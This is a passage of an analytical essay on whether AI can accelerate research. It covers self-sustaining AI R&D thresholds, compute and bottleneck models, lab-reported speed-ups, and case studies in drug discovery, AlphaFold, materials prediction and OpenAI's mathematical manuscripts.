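The threshold is uncertain as well. A more recent estimate in the same paper, which counts all of the software, has algorithms improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9%. Ho and Whitfill's range for r puts the threshold between 8% and 13%. So it is reasonable to conclude that AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, but choosing different published inputs can reverse that conclusion.

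Budgets offer another way to estimate the same quantity. Cunningham and his co-authors calculate from older work that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the response of research to capabilities. For that response to reach 15%, running AI researchers would have to take up between half and all of the research budget. No company has published that share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026, but it did not disclose the share itself.

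Citing the same calculation, Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they think the gains are probably approaching it.

### The dispute over computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. A software loop, by definition, runs on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

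If small experiments are enough, the fixed stock of chips is not much of an obstacle. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more tests, and a larger AI workforce can choose those tests more carefully. But if an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best current model, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments. They let the same chips run larger tests, but they also make the best model effectively larger by the same proportion. Many more AI researchers then wait for results from the same number of useful experiments.

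Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to find out which account is right by looking at how AI companies had shifted between hiring researchers and buying computing power as their relative prices changed. The data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of the best models, but that it remains possible if they don't. They could not tell from the historical data which assumption holds.

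The strongest evidence for the pessimistic view is that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only about 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, helps greatly when computing power is plentiful and much less when it is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms do nothing once they outrun the computing power available to use them. Then even a perfect AI researcher would make no further progress until someone built more data centres.

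The evidence also fits a more optimistic reading. Companies that expect to have more chips every year have good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. They may have found few ways to get more from a fixed amount of computing power because they were not looking for them. Researchers have also learned to predict the behavior of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions.

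A company could help narrow the dispute with an experiment that gives some research teams more researchers, others more computing power, and others both, then compares their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a cheaper version that adds AI labour instead of people, or a survey asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips. These methods would show how well labour can replace computing power today, but not how well it could do so after the workforce had grown a thousandfold.

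### What the laboratories report

Almost all the evidence on how much AI already contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that code merged per engineer rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more research progress.

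A more relevant self-reported measure is how much of the research AI runs. Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and report that its share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

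The 26% figure is not comparable with the thresholds of 13% to 20%, because it covers only Anthropic's own research, while those thresholds are for AI's share of the world's research on chips. For a loop that runs through software alone, the threshold is 100% if r is 1, 83% if r is 1.2, and 53% if r is 1.9. The share of tasks that Claude leads is also not the same as the share of research effort it supplies, because the easiest tasks to hand over may be the least valuable.

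Anthropic has also tested judgment, which is harder to automate than coding. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in a research project, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

The nearest thing to an outside check was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of test results. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times the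 pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and concluded that growth in computing power did not explain it.

METR's figure is far below the speedup that staff perceive. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap would make sense if coding and analysis are only part of the work and the rest has sped up much less. Anthropic's researchers still use its models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that the models' independent contributions could soon matter more.

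METR's index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Cunningham and his co-authors think acceleration is more likely in such tasks than in general, because AI can practise on them and see immediately whether it has succeeded. A company could therefore make very fast progress in coding and mathematics while its models improved much less at work that is harder to check. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

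A doubling of pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. Research speeds up as people hand more tasks to AI, but the gain ends when no tasks are left to hand over, unless r is high enough for the loop to continue on its own. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout. Even so, the estimate is notable given earlier expectations. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and a group of proven forecasters gave 8%. Research pace and growth in effective computing power are different measures, but one leading company may already be a good part of the way to a tripling.

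Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned readers that they would have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

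## How the slowest research tasks limit the jump

Some Anthropic staff perceived a 12-fold speed-up from AI, while METR estimated 1.9-fold. A gap that large can arise when AI speeds up only part of a job. If AI does half of a job 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly, and so limits the whole job, a bottleneck or weak link. How much bottlenecks limit the jump in research output depends on whether researchers can make up for a slow task by doing more of a fast one.

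### A project with two tasks

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a drug project consists of designing molecules and testing them, and designing becomes 1% cheaper relative to testing. A team that wants the most progress for its money will then do about σ% more designing relative to testing. If σ is large, the team does much more designing and runs fewer tests. If σ is 0, each design needs a fixed number of tests, so cheaper designs do not change the mix.

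Suppose both tasks start with an output of 1. Designing rises to 10 and then without limit, while testing stays at 1. Progress is an average of the two outputs, and σ determines which kind of average.

| σ | Type of average | Progress when designing reaches 10 | Progress when designing is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Ordinary average | 5.5 | No limit |
| 1 | Geometric average | 3.2 | No limit |
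| 0.5 | Harmonic average | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, progress has a ceiling, however good the team becomes at designing. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) uses the harmonic case to argue against the more radical forecasts. If AI did half the tasks in cancer research perfectly and for free, he says, the harmonic average of one and infinity would still be two.

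A team can make somewhat more progress than the table shows by reassigning its people. Once designing takes none of their time, the half of the team that used to design can test instead. This doubles testing, and with σ at 0.5, progress reaches 4 rather than 2.

### Benjamin Jones's model

The model in Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper accounts for this movement of people and money. It treats research as many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A team with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more work per dollar than a person, and it divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

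The share of research spending that goes to machines, s, determines what happens when the machines improve. A 1% improvement speeds up progress by s%. American and OECD figures put researchers' pay at about two thirds of R&D spending, so s is about a third and the gain is about 0.33%. Larger improvements bring less than this suggests, because machine tasks take up less of the budget as they get cheaper. If machines become m times as productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by:

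k = [1 − s · (1 − m^(−(1−σ)))]^(−1/(1−σ))

As m grows without limit, this becomes:

k = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

This k is the same initial jump in research efficiency as in the earlier examples. With s at one third and σ at 0.5, machines ten times as good make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as good make it 2.0 times as fast. Infinitely good machines would make it 2.25 times as fast, which is 1.5 times 1.5. One factor of 1.5 comes from moving the third of the budget that used to pay for machines to people's tasks, and the other comes from the machine tasks no longer pulling down the average.

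Even 2.25 is probably too high, because the third of spending that doesn't go on pay also covers buildings, materials, electricity and laboratory instruments. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks and the rest stay as they are, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

Both results follow from one formula. Let u be the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks AI leaves unchanged. Infinitely good AI at everything else multiplies the rate of progress by u^(−1/(1−σ)), which is 1/u² when σ is 0.5. In the first case u is two thirds, and in the second it is five sixths. At this σ, a tenfold speed-up requires u to be below about 32%, and a hundredfold speed-up requires it to be below 10%.

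In the earlier worked example, with β at 3.1, a k of 2.25 produces about 19 years of normal progress in the first decade, compared with 49 for a k of 10. Jones argues that even modest multiples matter. Raising growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of 1.44, and keeping it there for 150 years would make people about 50 times as rich as they were at the start. But if ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, a single 1.44-fold jump eventually leaves technology only about 12% above its old path.

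### When AI takes over people's tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people do now, which shrinks u directly. The next table keeps s at one third and σ at 0.5. Its last column adds Jones's assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks. Both columns apply the improvement to every machine, including laboratory instruments.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are infinitely good | Speed-up if machines are ten times as good as now |
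|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 36 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 225 | 14 |
| All | No limit | 22 |

A tenfold speed-up needs AI to take over at least about 53% of people's research tasks, and at 53% the AI has to be infinitely good. At 80%, machines about ten times as good as today's are enough. Fitting a century of progress into a decade, which took a k of about 58 in the worked example, would require AI that is infinitely good at about 80% of people's tasks.

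In this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, but automating more tasks does little on its own. If AI took over every human task at the quality of today's machines, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. Jones's assumptions imply that machines now do about four times as much work per dollar as people, so giving them the remaining tasks saves only a limited amount.

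The 225-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption that laboratory equipment also becomes infinitely good. If AI takes over 90% of people's tasks, but instruments, buildings and materials worth a sixth of today's research spending stay as they are, the limit falls from 225 to 18 by the 1/u² rule. Even if AI took over all of people's tasks, the limit would be only 36. With that equipment unchanged, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 78% of people's tasks instead of 53%.

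### Evidence on the strength of bottlenecks

All of these limits assume a σ of 0.5, and they depend heavily on it. With s at one third, infinitely good machines speed up progress 1.5 times at a σ of 0, 3.4 times at two thirds, 7.6 times at 0.8, 58 times at 0.9, and without limit at 1.

The main evidence for 0.5 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones, who in 2019 estimated a rule of this kind for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But their estimates rely on differences between researchers, not machines, so they show how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. That may differ from how far a million computer-generated designs can make up for a shortage of tests.

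Benjamin Jones replies that the same principles apply, which may be true, but the teams in the data had organised their work around the costs of human labour. If thinking became almost free, researchers would have a strong reason to invent methods that use a lot of it and few experiments, so σ could be higher over a decade than over a year. It could also be lower than 0.5 where a step is physically unavoidable, since a more skilled teammate can't shorten the time a cell takes to divide.

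Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that a program's overall speed is a harmonic average of the speeds of its steps. This analogy supports an even tighter limit than he draws from it. If steps that take a third of the running time become instantaneous, the program runs 1.5 times as fast. His model gives the same result when σ is 0, because the program has to do every step a fixed number of times and cannot substitute one for another.

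Another sign of strong bottlenecks is that a single mistake can ruin a whole project. An AI system that answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent grade, because each wrong answer loses only its own marks. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed and AI gets each right 98% of the time, it succeeds only 36% of the time unless someone catches the errors. Jones adds that statistical software does in minutes what would take an economist a lifetime, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much.

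### Mathematics and software against drugs and particle physics

A national average of u hides large differences between fields. In mathematics and much of software, almost every step takes place inside a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, examines what happens when AI can both propose a result and check it inside a computer.

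One of DeBardeleben's examples is the degree-diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the best known networks for 126 combinations of these limits. Between January and 7 October 2026, they added 192 new records, which changed 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben warns that the older log is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the surge.

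In a larger example, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs come with versions that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify, but the rest may contain errors. DeBardeleben concludes that progress is now limited by the work of checking and correcting the results and absorbing them into mathematics. So u is small but not zero in mathematics.

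Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, compares fields by dividing research into four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. In drug discovery, AI can search billions of candidates out of about 10^60 possible druglike molecules. Clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, so the bottleneck has moved to testing. In chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the chip's purpose and architecture, and factories still have to manufacture the chip reliably. Software can go through all four stages thousands of times on a computer, although experiments in AI research still compete for scarce computing power.

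Particle physics is an even harder case, because physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and only accelerators can supply the data. More theories would add almost nothing until someone built a bigger accelerator.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to an input is what a little more of it adds. An air force with too few planes gains little from another pilot. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, applies this idea to AI and asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and lists five things that would still hold them back:

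- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent system could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits limit what researchers can do, as with the rules on clinical trials.
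- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei claims that AI would be heavily constrained at first but would gradually find ways around most of these limits, except for physical laws. For example, it might develop a cell-culture test that replaces an animal experiment, or help build the accelerator that supplies missing data.

He uses this reasoning to predict that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He notes that the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many of these discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known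 about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.

This evidence supports high returns to intelligence, but less firmly than Amodei suggests. It's easy to see in hindsight that CRISPR could have been put to use earlier, but much harder to know how many other bacterial curiosities would have led nowhere. Researchers who make repeated discoveries may have better laboratories and more funding. Amodei also sells the technology whose returns he is estimating.

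Amodei's forecast is closer to Benjamin Jones's model than it looks. At a σ of 0.5, Jones finds that the country of geniuses brings a tenfold speed-up only if AI can do more than about half of people's research tasks. Amodei assumes that it can do nearly all of them, including running experiments through robots or by directing human assistants. But an assistant who carries out an experiment on an AI system's instructions is still doing a human task. Amodei and Jones disagree mostly about how much of biology consists of such work.

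Jones and Amodei also treat time differently. Jones's model measures progress per dollar and includes no delays. Amodei separates the time one chain of experiments takes from the number of chains that can run at once. If a discovery needs five year-long experiments in sequence, it takes at least five years, however intelligent the researchers are, but a thousand such chains can run in parallel. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very doubtful about 100 years of progress in one. Parallel chains still need laboratories and patients, whose cost Jones's model counts.

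### Ways around the bottlenecks

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that even Amodei is too cautious, since nobody can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the limits he describes. That is a fair point about what could eventually happen, but each proposed workaround has its own limits.

The simplest way to ease the limit set by slow experiments is to get more out of each one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a search through a huge number of possible combinations, with AI predicting which ones are worth trying. They multiply together the productivity of the four stages of research, and measure the design stage by how productive each test is. If better predictions raised the share of drug candidates that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number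 of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

Because this model multiplies the stages, a tenfold gain in design raises total output tenfold, however slow testing is, so it has no ceiling like Jones's. Agrawal and colleagues describe any weak stage as a bottleneck, but in their formula it lowers output without limiting the proportional gains from other stages. Limits appear once predictions are nearly perfect, because a trial's success rate can't exceed 100%. Agrawal and colleagues also expect human judgment to remain essential for the next decade or so, especially where data are sparse, because AI predicts best for cases that fall between examples it has already seen.

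Better drug candidates can also make each trial smaller. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes many patients. Under the usual statistical rules, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well.

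AI could also carry knowledge between fields. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, a problem Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers therefore specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Designing and making a modern jet engine takes people from about 30 PhD disciplines. Jones cites Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that papers and patents have less impact the further researchers move from their previous work, and that this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

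AI systems train on text from every field, so they may not face the same penalty. If the burden of knowledge is partly why ideas get harder to find, removing it could also lower β and make a burst last longer. But breadth has limits. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still finding new links between concepts, but new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point.

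The most direct way to shrink u is to have AI run the laboratory. In a closed-loop laboratory, AI proposes an experiment, operates the instruments, analyses the result and chooses the next measurement. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to help most where samples, procedures and instruments are easy to standardise, and less with field studies, unique observations or large shared facilities, where instrument hours are fixed. He accepts that AI should also make it easier to choose experiments and interpret their results, but reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.

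The last possibility is that AI takes over tasks fast enough to keep the bottlenecks from limiting the jump, as Chan and colleagues suggest for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: the same chips can do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. When σ is below 1, the ceiling eventually limits the first effect. The second raises the ceiling, by about 2% for each 1% reduction in the human-only share when σ is 0.5.

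Once only the tasks humans must do limit research, and if r is 1, a 1% improvement in AI needs to shrink the share of those tasks by just over 0.5% to sustain the acceleration. Each improvement could shrink that share by much less if the last tasks are the hardest to automate.

### When more automation slows the growth of knowledge

In all of these models, giving AI more tasks never slows research down. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, show how it could. In their model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how different those ideas are. Combining very different ideas is riskier but leads to larger advances. A firm that succeeds earns monopoly profits until the next innovation replaces its product.

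AI makes distant combinations easier, which encourages firms to attempt them. It also makes research cheaper for everyone, so competitors multiply and each monopoly ends sooner. A distant combination gives those competitors more opportunities than a nearby one, so the firm that makes it speeds up its own replacement. Beyond some level of automation, this outweighs the first effect and firms switch to smaller, safer advances.

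In the main simulation, firms are most ambitious when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that point, the growth of knowledge keeps speeding up because discoveries become more frequent. In a second group of settings, where distant discoveries are more valuable and open up more opportunities for rivals, ambition peaks at about 25% automation. The growth of knowledge peaks at about 70%, after which more automation slows it.

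Bazzichi and colleagues picked these settings to explore the model, so the 70% is not a forecast. The simulations compare economies that have settled at different levels of automation and do not follow one economy through a burst. The slowdown comes from firms' incentives. Weak links play no part in it, because σ is 1 in the research rule. Policy could therefore change the slowdown, and Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer or stronger protection for innovators would encourage more ambitious research. Growth in their model depends on both the number and the size of discoveries, so the number could keep rising while the growth of knowledge slowed.

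## When research output jumps and usable results do not

In real research too, output at one stage has jumped while useful results have not, because only that stage became much faster. Researchers generate candidates, such as molecules, crystals or proofs, check whether each is what it appears to be, and select the few that deserve more work. Since the 1980s, new technology has sped up generating candidates far more than checking or selecting them.

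### Drug screening since the 1980s

For most of the twentieth century, chemists made candidate drugs one at a time and biologists tested them on animals or living tissue. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies replaced much of this work with combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening. Combinatorial chemistry joins chemical building blocks in many combinations to make thousands of molecules at once. In high-throughput screening, robots test those molecules against a single protein thought to cause a disease. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, report that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold over those two decades. The cost of screening a library of compounds fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s.

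Over the same period, drug companies got fewer drugs for their money. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a fall of roughly 80-fold. Scannell and colleagues call this Eroom's law, after Moore's Law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline began decades before the new methods arrived and continued after they did.

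GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 screening campaigns for new antibiotics between 1995 and 2001 and found five leads, meaning compounds good enough to develop further (Payne et al., *Drugs for Bad Bugs*, 2007). In 2012, the chemists David Newman and Gordon Cragg reviewed thirty years of approved drugs and found only one that combinatorial chemistry had produced from scratch, although the method had helped chemists improve many others.

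Benjamin Jones's task model explains why an 800-fold gain in one step might do little for the total. It cannot explain a fall, because in that model speeding up one task never slows the others. Scannell and colleagues offer four reasons for a fall. Each new drug has to beat a growing stock of older ones, many of them now cheap. Regulators have raised the standard of evidence. Companies hired and spent freely while profits were high. They also overestimated how much basic biology and brute-force screening could improve the odds in clinical trials.

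Testing more compounds can lead to a worse choice if the faster test is less accurate. Suppose a company tests a batch of compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and effects in patients both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations above average, the winner's expected effect is its score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The best of 1,000 compounds typically scores 3.24, and the best of 100,000 scores 4.39. At a correlation of 0.5, testing a hundred times as many compounds raises the winner's expected effect from 1.6 to 2.2. The company could get the same gain from the original 1,000 by improving the test's correlation to 0.68. If robots can test the larger batch only with a cruder test, and its correlation is below 0.37, the winner will be worse on average than the one from the smaller batch.

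Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, work through a fuller version and conclude that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds. They suspect that the industry gave up too much correlation for volume when it moved from testing on animals and tissue to testing on isolated proteins. That is hard to confirm, because companies rarely learn how rejected compounds would have worked in patients, but it fits what happened later. The decline stopped around 2010, and Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, attribute this partly to better information about which proteins drive a disease. Such information improves selection, the step that had limited the gains from the earlier jump in throughput.

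### AlphaFold and protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and by 2022 biologists had around 200,000 laboratory-determined shapes. That year DeepMind's public database passed 200 million predictions. Checking these predictions is less of a problem than checking drug-screening results, because AlphaFold gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, so biologists can see which parts not to rely on.

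The measured effect on science is much smaller than a thousandfold. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, analysed AlphaFold's users, and DeepMind publicised the results in 2025. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 increased their submissions of new experimental structures by over 40%. Clinical papers were about twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold, and patents also cited it more often. Laboratories that adopt a new tool early are probably stronger to begin with, so some of the gap may not be due to AlphaFold. More structures and citations are also several steps away from a drug.

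Knowing a protein's shape lets chemists test on a computer whether a molecule will fit it, which they call docking. Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023), in *How Accurately Can One Predict Drug Binding Modes Using AlphaFold Models?*, found that docking into AlphaFold's predictions was not significantly more accurate than docking into older computer models, and much less accurate than docking into laboratory structures. However, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold2 Structures Guide Prospective Ligand Discovery*, found that for two receptors, AlphaFold's structures led to working molecules about as often as laboratory structures did.

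Even on the favourable result, AlphaFold gives chemists what a laboratory structure would have given them, only sooner. Drug companies already had laboratory structures for many popular targets. Scannell and colleagues note that the labour needed to solve one by X-ray crystallography fell more than a thousandfold over the decades in which drug research became less efficient. Lack of a protein's structure rarely held up a drug programme. More often, companies chose the wrong protein, or found out only in trials that a drug aimed at a well-chosen protein did not help patients. Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind founded in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, first expected human trials by the end of 2025, but Hassabis later moved the date to the end of 2026.

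### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports trial results for molecules from companies that specialise in AI. In Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 molecules passed, against a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase II trials, which are usually the first real test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 passed, about the historical rate. With only ten Phase II trials, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the data fit both a large improvement and a large deterioration.

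The pattern still makes sense, because AI can learn from thousands of known molecules which ones the body absorbs and tolerates, but has far fewer examples of which proteins are worth targeting in which disease. If the Phase I gain is real and the later phases stay as they were, the same number of candidates would yield between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many drugs. That would be worth having, but it is far smaller than the 800-fold rise in molecules that chemists once achieved.

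The most closely watched case is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and each group had fewer than 20 patients.

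Nimbus and Schrödinger designed zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, by combining physics simulations with machine learning. Takeda, which now owns it, announced in December 2025 that the drug had met its goals in two Phase III trials. Fast design succeeded here, but others had already done much of the work of selecting the target. The protein was well established as a target, and another company had won approval for a drug against it in 2022.

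Other programmes failed for biological reasons. BenevolentAI's eczema drug did not relieve symptoms in a 2023 trial, and Recursion dropped its treatment for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. No drug designed mainly by AI had won approval by the end of 2025. This is partly due to the ordinary delay between discovery and approval, since few of these drugs had been in development long enough to finish all three trial phases.

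### New materials

In November 2023, *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, reported that a DeepMind system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. About 381,000 of them looked stable, meaning they should not break down into other compounds, compared with roughly 48,000 stable crystals identified by earlier work. Laboratories working independently had already made 736 of the predicted crystals.

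Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, went through the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one. Others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

Checking went wrong as well. Alongside GNoME, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the 41 was new. In about two thirds of cases, the robots had probably made a known compound in which two similar elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predicted compound had each element in its own positions. The software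 that read the X-ray patterns could not reliably tell the two apart. A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but a laboratory that runs continuously also makes errors faster when its checks are unreliable.

Even when a crystal is correctly predicted to be stable, most of the work of selecting a useful material remains. Stability is relatively easy to compute, but a battery maker also needs to know how well the crystal conducts, what it costs and whether a factory can make it by the tonne. GNoME's list lacks most of that information.

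For a few months, one study seemed to show that AI was helping scientists discover new materials and turn them into products. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported in late 2024 that an AI tool had helped 1,018 scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and produce 17% more new product prototypes. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The figures are worthless as evidence, though people still cite them in arguments about AI and research.

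### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest field to check, because verifying a proof requires no lab experiments or clinical trials. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are the largest test of this so far. They fall into 372 families, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* explains that a family may contain several proofs of the same discovery or several of its consequences. Nearly all of the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

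At OpenAI's figure of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, the 372 families took roughly 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts. If one specialist refereed each manuscript in a week, the whole set would take about fifteen working years, and a week is optimistic for some of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians worked together to verify and explain the argument. Assigning nine mathematicians to every family would mean filling more than 3,300 places on such teams.

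OpenAI published about 50% of its 722 math manuscripts without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the repository's description, in which about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

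Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects how much checking people had done by then. A better guide is a test by a research group that includes Liu, a Stanford mathematician, which found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts it ran through its own AI checker. The group has an interest in its checker's success, and 11 manuscripts are too few to give a rate for the whole release. A mistake also does not always invalidate a result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable and a few will contain serious errors, and he worries most about the proofs without a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

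Errors can also spread from one paper to another. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of 38 of the families, lists work that depends on other papers in the same release. Mathematicians who build on an unchecked result have to check everything it depends on, as the three withdrawals showed on a small scale.

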